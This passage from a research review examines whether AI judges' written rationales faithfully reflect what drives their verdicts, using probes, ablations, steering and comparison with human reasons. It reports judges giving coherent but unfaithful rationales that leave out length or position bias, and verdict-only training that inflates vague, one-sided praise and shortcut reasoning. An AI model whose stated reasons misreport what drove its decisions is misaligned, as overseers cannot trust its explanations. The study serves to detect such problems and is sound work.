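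When Maiya and colleagues ablated the probe directions at every layer in five models and asked for verdicts as usual, F1 changed by at most 0.03. They took this as evidence that the judges did not use those directions, even though the directions could easily be mistaken for the judge's own sense of which answer is better. They suggested two reasons. Several directions may carry the same information, so a judge can lose one and rely on the others. The probe also reads the activations after an answer is already in the prompt, so it may detect agreement with an existing statement, which may work differently from choosing between two answers.

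Mukherjee and Sitaram tested decoding on a harder set, the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6%. On the easy part, the median for the same judges' verdicts was 89%.

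Length accounts for some of the probe's accuracy. On this set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe trained on human labels can learn the same rule. The researchers therefore removed whatever nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could predict, and trained the probe again. Its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the human labels. About half of the probe's original advantage over guessing remained.

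The probe learned from people how to combine the information in the activations, and the judge may never have combined it that way. The surviving half is therefore not necessarily a judgment that the judge reached but failed to express. A probe trained on LLMBar also failed on another dataset, RewardBench 2, which is hard to explain if the probe had merely uncovered a single internal preference.

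The 45.6% figure should also be treated with caution. Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict from the probabilities of the verdict tokens at one position, and Villuri and colleagues found that a verdict forced in this way can differ from the one a judge would write. One of the judges, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, answered in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between the forced verdict and the one the judge would have given in its own words.

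Across eight sets of pairs, the probe's advantage was largest where length alone predicted the human label well (correlation 0.90). Probing gave no gain on two Indian-language sets where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The judges' own scores correlated with human scores at −0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other, and the probe's scores at 0.017 and −0.053.

Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this result, because a judge that sees only one answer cannot exploit a difference in length. But the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human ones, which left plenty of room for improvement. The activations may not have contained the relevant information, or 80 human scores per set may have been too few to find it. Either would produce the same result, so the result does not show that the judges' scores reflected their internal assessments.

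A probe can be useful even if it doesn't show that the judge uses the information the probe finds. A small model trained on preference labels for LLMBar chose the better answer in 46.3% of test pairs when the labels came from the judge's verdicts and 78.7% when they came from a probe. However, preferring the shorter answer would score close to 78.7% on this set, so the small model may have learned little more than that preference.

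### Locating position and length bias

To test what influences the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened in 41 of the judges. They first patched in activations from a run with the two answers swapped, at one depth after another. In the median judge, patching first flipped the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, but a direct readout of the activations did not match the final verdict until about 91%. These estimates are coarse because they tried only ten depths, on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

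"Early" means something different here than in a forced-verdict test. Both depths are layers within the processing of a single token, so they don't show whether a judge decides before it writes its reasons. A swapped run also differs from the original in everything that depends on order, so a flip shows where the verdict becomes changeable but doesn't identify what the verdict is based on.

Ablating the attention heads that ranked highest for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. Ablating heads selected on one set of questions reduced the bias by 51% on other questions. This comes close to showing that biased verdicts normally depend on these heads, because removing the heads' ordinary contribution removed a large part of the bias. The rest, roughly half or more, must have come from other parts of the network.

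The researchers found a direction for length in each judge's activations and ablated it. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past zero, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before. Length had been influencing verdicts, but removing its influence corrected no more of them than it made wrong. A rationale such as "B won partly because it was longer" might therefore be true without explaining why the judge was wrong.

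### Attribution and causation

Rerunning a model for every component is slow, so researchers often use a shortcut called direct logit attribution, which needs only one run. The final score for a verdict token is roughly a sum of terms, one for each component, and the method treats each term as that component's contribution.

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this ranking with the effect of removing each component. The correlation was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution was highest at layer 30, but removal had its largest effect at layer 18.

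The shortcut misses any effect that a component has through other components. Suppose an attention head at layer 18 detects which answer came first and adds 1 point directly to that answer's score. An MLP at layer 25 takes the head's output as input and adds 4 more. Attribution credits the head with 1 point and the MLP with 4, but removing the head eliminates all 5. In the real judges, an average of 82% of the biased effect was indirect.

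For reward models that output a number instead of text, the correlation was 0.32. An earlier calculation on stored activations gave about 0.97, but a check with random components showed that this was an artefact. A chart of the components said to be responsible for a verdict can therefore be as plausible and as unfaithful as a written rationale, and needs to be tested separately.

### Steering along a bias direction

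In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to particular cues. Their judges scored one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. They changed 4,500 answers in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, without altering the facts or the logic. Some changes added a note about what earlier reviewers thought, a "[citation needed]" marker, or a statement that the author was a known extremist.

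Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average score of 5.84. An unfavourable reviewer note lowered this to 4.28, and even a favourable one lowered it to 5.38. Human raters compared answers with and without four of these kinds of cue and found them equal in quality.

The researchers then recorded activations in three open judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, just before each printed its score. They estimated a direction from pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least 2 points, using several methods, such as averaging the difference between activations with and without the cue. Adding the direction to a clean answer's activations should reproduce the bias, and subtracting it when the cue is present should undo the bias.

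Both worked in Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns of figures below show how many points the scores of clean answers moved. The last column shows how much of the bias disappeared when the researchers subtracted the direction, measured on answers they had not used to find it.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random direction | Bias undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
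| Reviewer note | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 51% |
| Citation markers | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 | – |
| "Not reviewed by any human" | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 45% |

Changes of the same size in random directions had 6 to 11 times less effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result. This is strong evidence that the tested direction influences the verdict.

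It is less clear what the directions represent. Because Xu and colleagues selected pairs in which the score had moved a long way, a direction may partly represent "give a lower score", whatever the reason. Directions from other cues produced 39% to 45% of the effect, so a substantial part of it was not specific to the cue. Steering along a direction taken from answers that deserve a low score would help test this. If that had the same effect, the remaining difference would be weak evidence of bias.

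Subtracting a fixed amount along the direction can raise a score whether or not the cue had lowered it through that direction, so undoing the bias this way does not establish that the judge uses it. Patching the activation back to its value without the cue would be a better test. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to produce biased scores, and say that other experiments are needed to show whether it is the judge's natural pathway.

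The directions were also used to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks held out of training, a simple predictor had an AUC of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. A more complex predictor did better on the benchmarks used in training, but its AUC was only 0.75 on the held-out ones.

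The text reader had a harder task because it had no information about the particular judge. The activations came from just before the judge printed its score, so they presumably already contained most of what determined it. A stricter test would compare the activations with the score itself, to find out whether they indicate that a score is unfair or mainly that it is low.

### When the answer format changes the verdict

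A verdict can also depend on the answer format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings from 1 to 5 with labels such as Yes or No. In the paper's example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale, but both understate how similar the descriptions are.

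The researchers traced the connections that mattered for each format in five open models. They used a form of attribution to find candidate connections, then tested these by restoring them in a run with altered input. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the original judgment.

Ratings and labels relied on some of the same components, mainly in the middle and later layers. Feldhus and colleagues call these shared components the Latent Evaluator. Other components were used for only one format. For a grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed were used for both formats, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for labels.

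Ablating the shared components disrupted judging, but it could have disrupted other abilities too. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered accuracy on clinical medicine questions from 78% to 48%. Ablating the same number of random components lowered it to about 20%, so the shared components were less important for medicine than the random ones. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was lower after ablating the shared components (18%) than after ablating random ones (56%), so in that model the shared components were not specific to judging.

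To test whether the shared components carry the judgment itself, the researchers took their activations from a prompt that led to a top rating and patched them into a prompt that asked for a label, where the judge would normally have given a negative one. On pairs from RewardBench, the closest of their tasks to ordinary judging, the patch flipped the label every time in Qwen2.5-7B, 41% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B, and 5% to 22% of the time in the other three models. In 17 of the 24 combinations they report, it flipped at most half of the labels.

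Feldhus and colleagues attribute most failures to the later, format-specific components, which they think receive a sound judgment but don't pass it on. They acknowledge that the patched activations might themselves be specific to the rating format. As evidence against this, they found that steering the same components along a single direction did change the output. Their explanation is plausible, but the patching results alone can't confirm it, because they interpret a flip as a sign that the shared components carry the judgment and a failure as a sign that something later blocked it.

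If they are right, a judge could assess two answers the same way under both formats and still give different verdicts. The format would then be one cause of the verdict, and a rationale about clarity or accuracy would leave it out.

### The judges had not written rationales

None of these four papers describes a probe or an intervention on a judge that had written its reasons before giving its verdict. Maiya and colleagues asked for a single choice and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". Feldhus and colleagues read the rating or label token, and say that chain of thought remains an open question. Xu and colleagues instructed the model to reply with only one whole number.

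Mukherjee and Sitaram included several reasoning models among their judges, but they read the verdict directly and describe no reasoning before it. Their paper also lists a figure of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which appears to be the share of verdicts fixed before the chain of thought, but it doesn't explain how they measured this.

The experiments locate causes of verdicts, but the judges gave no rationales that could be checked against those causes. The locations may also differ in a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The most important components at its verdict token may be the ones that copy a conclusion it has already written. The length or position of an answer would then have to influence the verdict earlier, while the judge reads the answers or writes about them.

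Xu and colleagues found some evidence that cues still matter when a judge reasons. Under a strict prompt, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 points with a chain of thought and 0.36 without one. Under a lenient prompt, the drops were 0.86 and 0.75. GPT-4.1's activations are not public, though, and these results cover its scores, not the content of its reasoning. Cox and colleagues steered models while they reasoned, but on two-option questions rather than comparisons between answers.

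### An experiment that would test the rationale

An experiment could give padded answers to an open-weight judge that writes a rationale before its verdict. Interventions could then show how the padding changes the verdict and test whether the judge's stated reason affects it.

1. The researchers run each pair several times with and without the padding. They keep pairs in which the padded answer wins only because of the padding, beyond what repeated runs would produce by chance.
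2. On separate pairs, they find one direction for length and another for the stated reason, such as an extra tip. They vary length and tips independently so that the two directions don't become mixed.
3. While the judge writes about a padded answer, they set its activations along the length direction to their typical value for unpadded answers. They then give the resulting rationale to the unaltered judge and record the verdict.
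4. In a separate run, they keep the original rationale and change the length direction only when the judge gives its verdict.
5. They repeat the third step with the direction for the tip and with a random direction, and have people check the original rationales for any mention of length or repetition.

The third step uses a typical activation value because the judge would soon be writing different words in the two runs, so copying activations token by token would not work.

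Suppose the researchers keep 100 pairs, and the original rationales all praise the extra tip and never mention length. The results might be:

| What the researchers change | Verdicts that move to the unpadded answer |
|---|---|
| Random direction, while the judge writes | 4 |
| Length, while the judge writes | 58 |
| Length, only at the verdict | 9 |
| The extra tip, while the judge writes | 12 |

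In this invented case, length caused more than half of the verdicts by changing what the judge wrote. The reason given in every rationale affected only a few. The change at the verdict had little effect, so most of these rationales would not be post-hoc justifications. They would still be unfaithful because they don't mention length, which shaped them.

The same method might work for influences that testers cannot easily remove from the text, such as how familiar an answer is to the judge. It would need directions that capture one property and little else. Longer answers usually contain more detail, for example, so researchers would have to check that changing the length direction did not also change the judge's representation of detail. A null result would also be hard to interpret, since Maiya and colleagues' ablations suggest that a judge can lose one direction and still use others that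 hold the same information.

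## How judges' reasons compare with human reasons

Researchers can compare a judge's written rationale with the reasons people gave for the same choice, even when the judge's weights are not public. The comparison shows whether the judge identified the same things people did, but it is much weaker evidence of what produced the verdict.

### Counting the human reasons that a judge also gives

Wang and colleagues, who reported the earlier advertising example, built their benchmark from HelpSteer3, a public collection of answer pairs for which people stated and explained their preferences. They used 1,000 pairs, split equally among general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 divided the human comments on each pair into separate points, removing vague remarks and merging duplicates. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven points, with an average of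 4.37.

The judge lists five reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict. A second model compares this list with the human one and scores each human point from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" cannot earn credit for several. For each pair:

rationale consistency = sum of the matched scores / number of human points

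A judge's overall score is the average over all pairs. In the advertising example, where the ads also had to mention playing a game in advance, o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose answer B and scored as follows:

| Expert's point | Given by o3 | Given by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | Yes | No |
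| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |
| Rationale consistency | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

Partial matches get partial credit. In another example, one of the three human reasons was that a story confusingly gave a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the answer "has a Hinata dragon", which received 0.25. It missed the other two reasons, so its score was 0.25/3, or 8.3%.

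The expert's last point in the table is a fault in B, the answer that won. It can't be a reason for choosing B, yet o3 earned a third of its credit for mentioning it. The point was included because Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep only specific problems, whichever answer they concerned. This instruction can also lead GPT-5 to discard a reason that someone gave for their choice. One annotator preferred an answer about Margaret Thatcher because it was "less subjective", and GPT-5 discarded the remark as a subjective evaluation. The lists also combine comments from several annotators, so they may not match any one person's reasons.

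The score measures recall, the share of human points that the judge found, so it doesn't fall if the judge's other reasons are false. Because the judge can give only five reasons, it can score at most 5/7, or 71%, on a pair with seven human points, although few pairs can have that many when the average is 4.37.

### Nineteen models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest. Models with similar accuracy often had quite different scores. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

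The researchers used a Qwen model to compare the lists for the main results, then repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-R1 to check whether the results depended on the model. The two sets of scores were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006. The researchers also tested judges on 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from a different group of annotators. The ranking of the judges was similar (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

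These checks support the ranking more than the figure of 0.4. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and the matching prompt included an instruction to be strict, "prioritizing low scores". Wang and colleagues also don't report how well one person's reasons match another's. A score of 0.4 would be close to human performance if two careful annotators shared only half of their points, but poor if they shared nearly all of them.

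### The main reason and the full list

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a looser measure on the same source of human judgments. Gemini 3 Pro combined the human comments on each pair into one reference rationale. It then identified the main points that decided the comparison and checked whether the judge's rationale contained them. The researchers call a right verdict without those points "spuriously correct":

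spurious correctness = right verdicts with a mismatched rationale / all right verdicts

The spurious correctness rate on HelpSteer3 ranged from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge. Accuracy again reflected little of this difference. RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%, but Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness rate was lower, at 40.0%.

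GPT-5 with reasoning on had a rate of 11.7%, so its rationales gave the main points for about 88% of its right verdicts. This is compatible with the low scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because a judge can usually give the deciding reason and still leave out many of the smaller faults that annotators listed. Wang and colleagues also included wrong verdicts, where a judge is less likely to share the human reasons.

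Gemini 3 Pro's own rate is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the references and checked the rationales. Lai and colleagues report validating its checks against human annotators, but a model may still match references it wrote itself more easily. For two other collections, which had preference labels but no human reasons, they told Gemini 3 Pro which answer had won and asked it to explain why. Those references are therefore post-hoc justifications, and a judge that matches them has matched a plausible argument for an answer already known to have won.

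### Coherent rationales for verdicts that people rejected

Researchers can also compare a rationale with the judge's own verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences and reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve AI judges did the same, writing their rationales before their verdicts.

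The researchers then gave each rationale to a small language model trained to tell whether one text implies another. They used it to find which of three statements the rationale supported most strongly: A is better, B is better, or the two are equally good. That statement became the rationale's implied verdict. The researchers left out Yoruba because the model was unreliable on human rationales in that language.

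In a control, the researchers removed every sentence containing a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally" to see whether the remaining text still indicated the verdict.

| Rationales and the verdict they imply | Original wording | Preference wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationales, the writer's own verdict | 82.7% | 71.1% |
| All judges' rationales, the judge's own verdict | 72.4% | 64.3% |
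| Rationales for wrong verdicts, the judge's own verdict | 65.8% | 59.0% |
| Rationales for wrong verdicts, the human verdict | 17.8% | 22.5% |

A judge's verdict counts as wrong here if it disagreed with the annotator's. Even in those cases, about two-thirds of the rationales implied the judge's own verdict, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among three options. The human figure of 82.7% covers all human rationales, so it is fairer to compare it with the 72.4% for all judges' rationales, a gap of about 10 points.

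The pattern remained after the explicit statements of preference were removed, which suggests that the reasons themselves supported the verdict. This control is rough, however, because it left in sentences such as "Response B is more natural" and removed some that contained real reasons. In one example, the reading model found almost no support for any of the three statements after the removal, so its choice among them meant little.

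People found the rationales even more coherent than the model did. Members of the research team read 390 rationales from AI judges in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the questions or answers. When the judge was wrong, they identified its verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human verdict from only 2%. When the judge was right, they identified its verdict from 85%. A rationale's coherence therefore doesn't help someone who reads only the rationale tell a right verdict from a wrong one.

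On average, rationales for right verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning, compared with 21% to 23% for wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues estimated these figures with the same reading model and did not check them against human judgments. Claude Sonnet 4 covered the most human reasoning, but its rationales implied its own verdict only 70.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other, although the reading model was also less reliable on some judges' writing.

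Asking judges for rationales did not consistently bring their verdicts closer to human ones. Average agreement, measured with equal weight given to A, B and ties, rose by 1.4 points when judges considered all five criteria together and fell by 1.5 points when they considered each separately. The rise came mainly from three weak judges that also began to give more readable verdicts.

### Sound reasons that the annotators left out

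A judge can score badly because it gives a valid reason that the annotators did not write down. One of Wang and colleagues' examples concerns a list of moves for a video-game character called Valencia. A judge pointed out that the losing answer had "novelists" instead of "movelist" and misspelled the character's name as "Valcia". Both errors are real, but the judge got no credit for them because the annotators had not listed them.

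The human points can also depend on a choice that a reasonable reader might make differently. In the advertising example, three of answer A's four ads broke the 100-character limit, but only if hashtags counted towards it. A judge that left hashtags out of its count would have checked the ads' length but disagreed with the expert about the rule.

One question in *PRIMEAPE* was about the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The human annotator preferred answer A as "richer and more detailed". Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred answer B, and its stated reason was that A listed benefits common to all online software rather than unique selling points. The judge's verdict counts as wrong, but its reason is more specific than the annotator's and follows more closely from the question.

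Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice can have several valid reasons, but they think the problem is small in practice. They argue that strong models would often miss the reference if many valid explanations existed, and few of them did. This is fair evidence that many pairs have one obvious deciding point. But strong models may also agree because they learned from similar data, and their agreement doesn't show that a weaker model's different reason was invalid.

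### People can misreport their reasons too

These comparisons use human reasons as the standard, but people's explanations of their own choices can also be unfaithful. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

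The stocking experiment resembles the tests for position bias in AI judges, since nothing about the stockings could explain the preference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead infer a likely cause from common ideas about why people choose things. An observer with the same ideas would often give the same explanation.

Newell and Shanks (2014) disputed this reading in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They suggested that shoppers had compared the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the best so far. When the pairs are identical, this rule favours the last one. Quality would then have been the immediate reason for the choice, as the shoppers said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons.

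Their explanation is plausible, but it only partly defends the shoppers. It has the same structure as the basil case in which length influences the reasons and the reasons produce the verdict. "This pair seemed best" would accurately report the last step but leave out something that changed the outcome.

The annotators in these experiments had more time and clearer instructions than the shoppers, and some of their reasons involved facts they could check, such as a missing product name. Those reasons may well have affected their choices. But the *PRIMEAPE* annotators chose an answer for each criterion before writing their reasons. They also chose answer A over answer B in 58% to 64% of the judgments that were not ties, on every criterion except safety. They may have preferred the first answer because of its position, or the better answer may have come first more often.

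If people infer the reasons for their choices from common ideas about quality, an AI judge trained on human writing could learn the same ideas. It might then give the same reasons as human annotators even if neither had reported what drove their choices.

### What a poor match says about the cause

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually has a narrower meaning, from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019), where it refers to a model that pretends to share its trainer's goals so that training will not change its own. The low score for o3-mini shows that its list differed from the expert's, but is not evidence that the model had a hidden goal or intended to mislead anyone.

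Even the milder claim that o3-mini was right for the wrong reasons depends on its rationale being faithful. Lai and colleagues also assume faithful rationales when they conclude that RRM-32B often bases its verdicts on unreliable shortcuts.

A tester could check the assumption by editing the answers, first adding the name "Tips" to each of A's ads and shortening them to fit the limit. If o3 still preferred B, the faults it named in A would not have been necessary for its verdict, despite its score of 75%. The tester could also remove from B the emoji and the heading that o3-mini praised. If o3-mini then switched to A, its stated reasons would have affected its verdict, and its rationale would be at least partly faithful despite its score of zero.

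Wang and colleagues also use rationale consistency as a reward in training. A judge could earn that reward by basing its verdicts on the reasons people give, or by learning to write those reasons even if its verdicts depend on something else.

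## What happens to rationales when only the verdict is rewarded

Most preference datasets record which of two answers people preferred but not why. Developers who train a generative reward model on such data usually reward it when its verdict matches the label and ignore the rationale it wrote first. This outcome-only training still changes the rationales, because the model learns from its whole output, not just the verdict.

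### How a reward for the verdict reaches the rationale

A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge samples several judgments of the same pair, and a program compares the reward for each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token in a judgment more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits that stop the judge from changing too much at once. The rationale's tokens get the same advantage as the verdict's, so training reinforces a bad reason that comes before a correct verdict as much as a good one.

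Suppose a judge samples four judgments of the advertisements for "Tips", where the expert preferred answer B. Two pick A and two pick B. Of the two that pick B, one gives three of the expert's four reasons, for a rationale score of 0.75, and the other praises the emoji, for a score of 0. The table compares outcome-only training with a reward that multiplies the outcome by the rationale score.

| Judgment | Outcome reward | Advantage | Outcome × rationale score | Advantage |
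|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks B, gives three of the expert's reasons | 1 | +1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Picks B, praises the emoji | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Picks A | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Picks A | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the multiplied reward, the group average is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.325, so the top judgment gets (0.75 − 0.1875) / 0.325 ≈ 1.73. Training now discourages the correct verdict with no matching reason as strongly as a wrong verdict. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how good the best rationale was, because any score above zero would get +1.73 if the other three judgments scored zero.

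*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a gentler design, which gives 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus of up to 1 if the critique resembles a human one. If the top judgment gets the full bonus, the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training still slightly reinforces the judgment that praises the emoji.

When all four verdicts are correct, outcome-only training gives every judgment an advantage of zero, so the judge learns nothing from the pair, however much the rationales differ. Either of the other rewards can still favour the better rationales. When all four verdicts are wrong, none of the three rewards provides a training signal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle this case in *EnGRICH* by having the judge revise one of its failed judgments using a list of points it missed or got wrong. They don't tell it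 which answer people preferred, so it can't simply switch its verdict.

When training rewards only the verdict, a type of rationale becomes more common, on average, only if it accompanies correct verdicts more often than the judge's other rationales do. Such training therefore doesn't automatically favour bad reasons. For example, if vague praise accompanied correct and wrong verdicts equally often, its positive and negative advantages would roughly cancel over many groups.

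### Vaguer reasons after training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with each of the two rewards from the table, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. For the rationale score, they used average precision, which takes the order of the judge's reasons into account. At each reason that matches a human point, a program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of human points.

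If people gave four reasons and the judge's first three match, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4 = 0.75. If the same three come after two that match nothing, the score falls to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.36. This gives the judge an incentive to list matching reasons first.

After training, Wang and colleagues measured rationale consistency, the share of the points humans made that a judge's rationale also makes. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in each reason, such as praising one answer without comparing it with the other.

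| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only | Outcome × rationale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, main test set | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons with one-sided praise | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The change in one-sided praise is much larger than the change in rationale consistency. Each pair in the main test set has three to seven human points, so the fall from 0.251 to 0.211 means the judge missed roughly one more human point in every four to eight pairs. Before training, the judge already missed three-quarters of the human points. Outcome-only training also led to more reasons about style alone and more claims that nobody could check against the answers.

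One-sided praise nearly disappeared under the combined reward, probably in part because the lists of human reasons contained only specific problems. A judge had to name such problems to earn the reward. On creative writing, the combined reward raised rationale consistency by only 0.014 over the untrained judge. Most of its advantage over outcome-only training there came from avoiding the drop that outcome-only training caused.

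The combined reward also led to more accurate verdicts than outcome-only training. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for the smaller judge and from 84.9% to 87.1% for the larger one. The gains were bigger on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one.

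Wang and colleagues then used both versions of the larger judge to train another model and tested that model on Arena Hard v2. Its score on creative writing was 41.1% before this training, 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% with the combined-reward judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap, so only the creative-writing result clearly favours the combined reward.

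### The decline depends on the judge

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a judge based on Qwen3-14B, but little change in one based on Qwen3-8B. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and compared outcome-only training with their own method, R-Align, under the same settings. R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the rationale contains the main points of a reference rationale. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, and GPT-OSS-120B checked the judge's rationales against them during training.

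The table shows spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationales lack the main points, on three sets of pairs. Lai and colleagues trained a model with each judge, and the last column shows that model's average score on eight tests. The model scored 53.9 before training.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE | Score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% | 58.1 |
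| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training raised spurious correctness by 7 to 9 points in the larger judge. In the smaller judge, the change ranged from −1.2 to +2.2 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome encourages superficial shortcuts, but the smaller judge's results give little support for this as a general rule.

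R-Align's rates are lower partly because its reward closely resembles the measure. The scores in the last column are more independent evidence that it improved the judges, since those tests didn't involve the reference rationales.

Lai and colleagues also argue that a judge's rationales predict its usefulness in training better than its accuracy does. Across their judges, the trained model's average score had a correlation of 0.366 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, and 0.947 with the share of pairs where the judge gave both a correct verdict and a matching rationale.

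That contrast seems to depend largely on one judge, RRM-32B. It was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B, but a model trained with it got much worse on the tests while the model's reward kept rising. Across the six judges in the table, the correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. RRM-32B may be an important warning, but six judges are too few to show that poor rationales caused the failure.

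### Scoring a rationale without a reference

Human reasons are expensive to collect, and a rationale can be sound without resembling them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore developed DECERT, which scores a rationale without a reference explanation. Its score is the geometric mean of three parts:

- **Soundness:** whether the answers support the rationale's factual claims, and whether its inferences follow from them.
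- **Coverage:** how many of the important differences between the answers it addresses. GPT-4o-mini lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
- **Decision support:** whether the points it establishes are enough to justify the verdict.

For decision support, DECERT assumes that every criterion the rationale leaves open goes against the verdict. In questions about code or science, correctness has a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. A rationale that establishes an advantage only in correctness doesn't secure its verdict, because the other criteria together weigh 0.60. If it also establishes an advantage in instruction following, the verdict is secured by 0.65 to 0.35.

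In one example, two answers calculate how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One correctly gives 6.62 hours, and the other gives about 5 minutes because of a unit conversion error. Two sampled judgments both picked the correct answer. The rationale that identified the error scored 0.98. The other, which described the 5-minute result as "factually correct" and preferred the right answer for more superficial reasons, scored 0.49. Outcome-only training would have given both judgments the same reward.

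DECERT trains its judge on ranked judgments instead of using GRPO. For each pair of answers, the researchers sampled eight judgments from two models, fine-tuned a judge on the best ones, and then trained it to prefer better judgments to worse ones. A judgment with a correct verdict always ranked above one with a wrong verdict. About 3,000 of the 8,000 comparisons were between two judgments with correct verdicts but rationales of different quality.

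Training with DECERT produced more accurate judges than outcome-only training on the same source data. RM-Bench accuracy was 67.0% rather than 63.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 76.2% rather than 73.5% for Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders was 42.6% rather than 39.1% for Llama, and 52.0% rather than 48.3% for Qwen.

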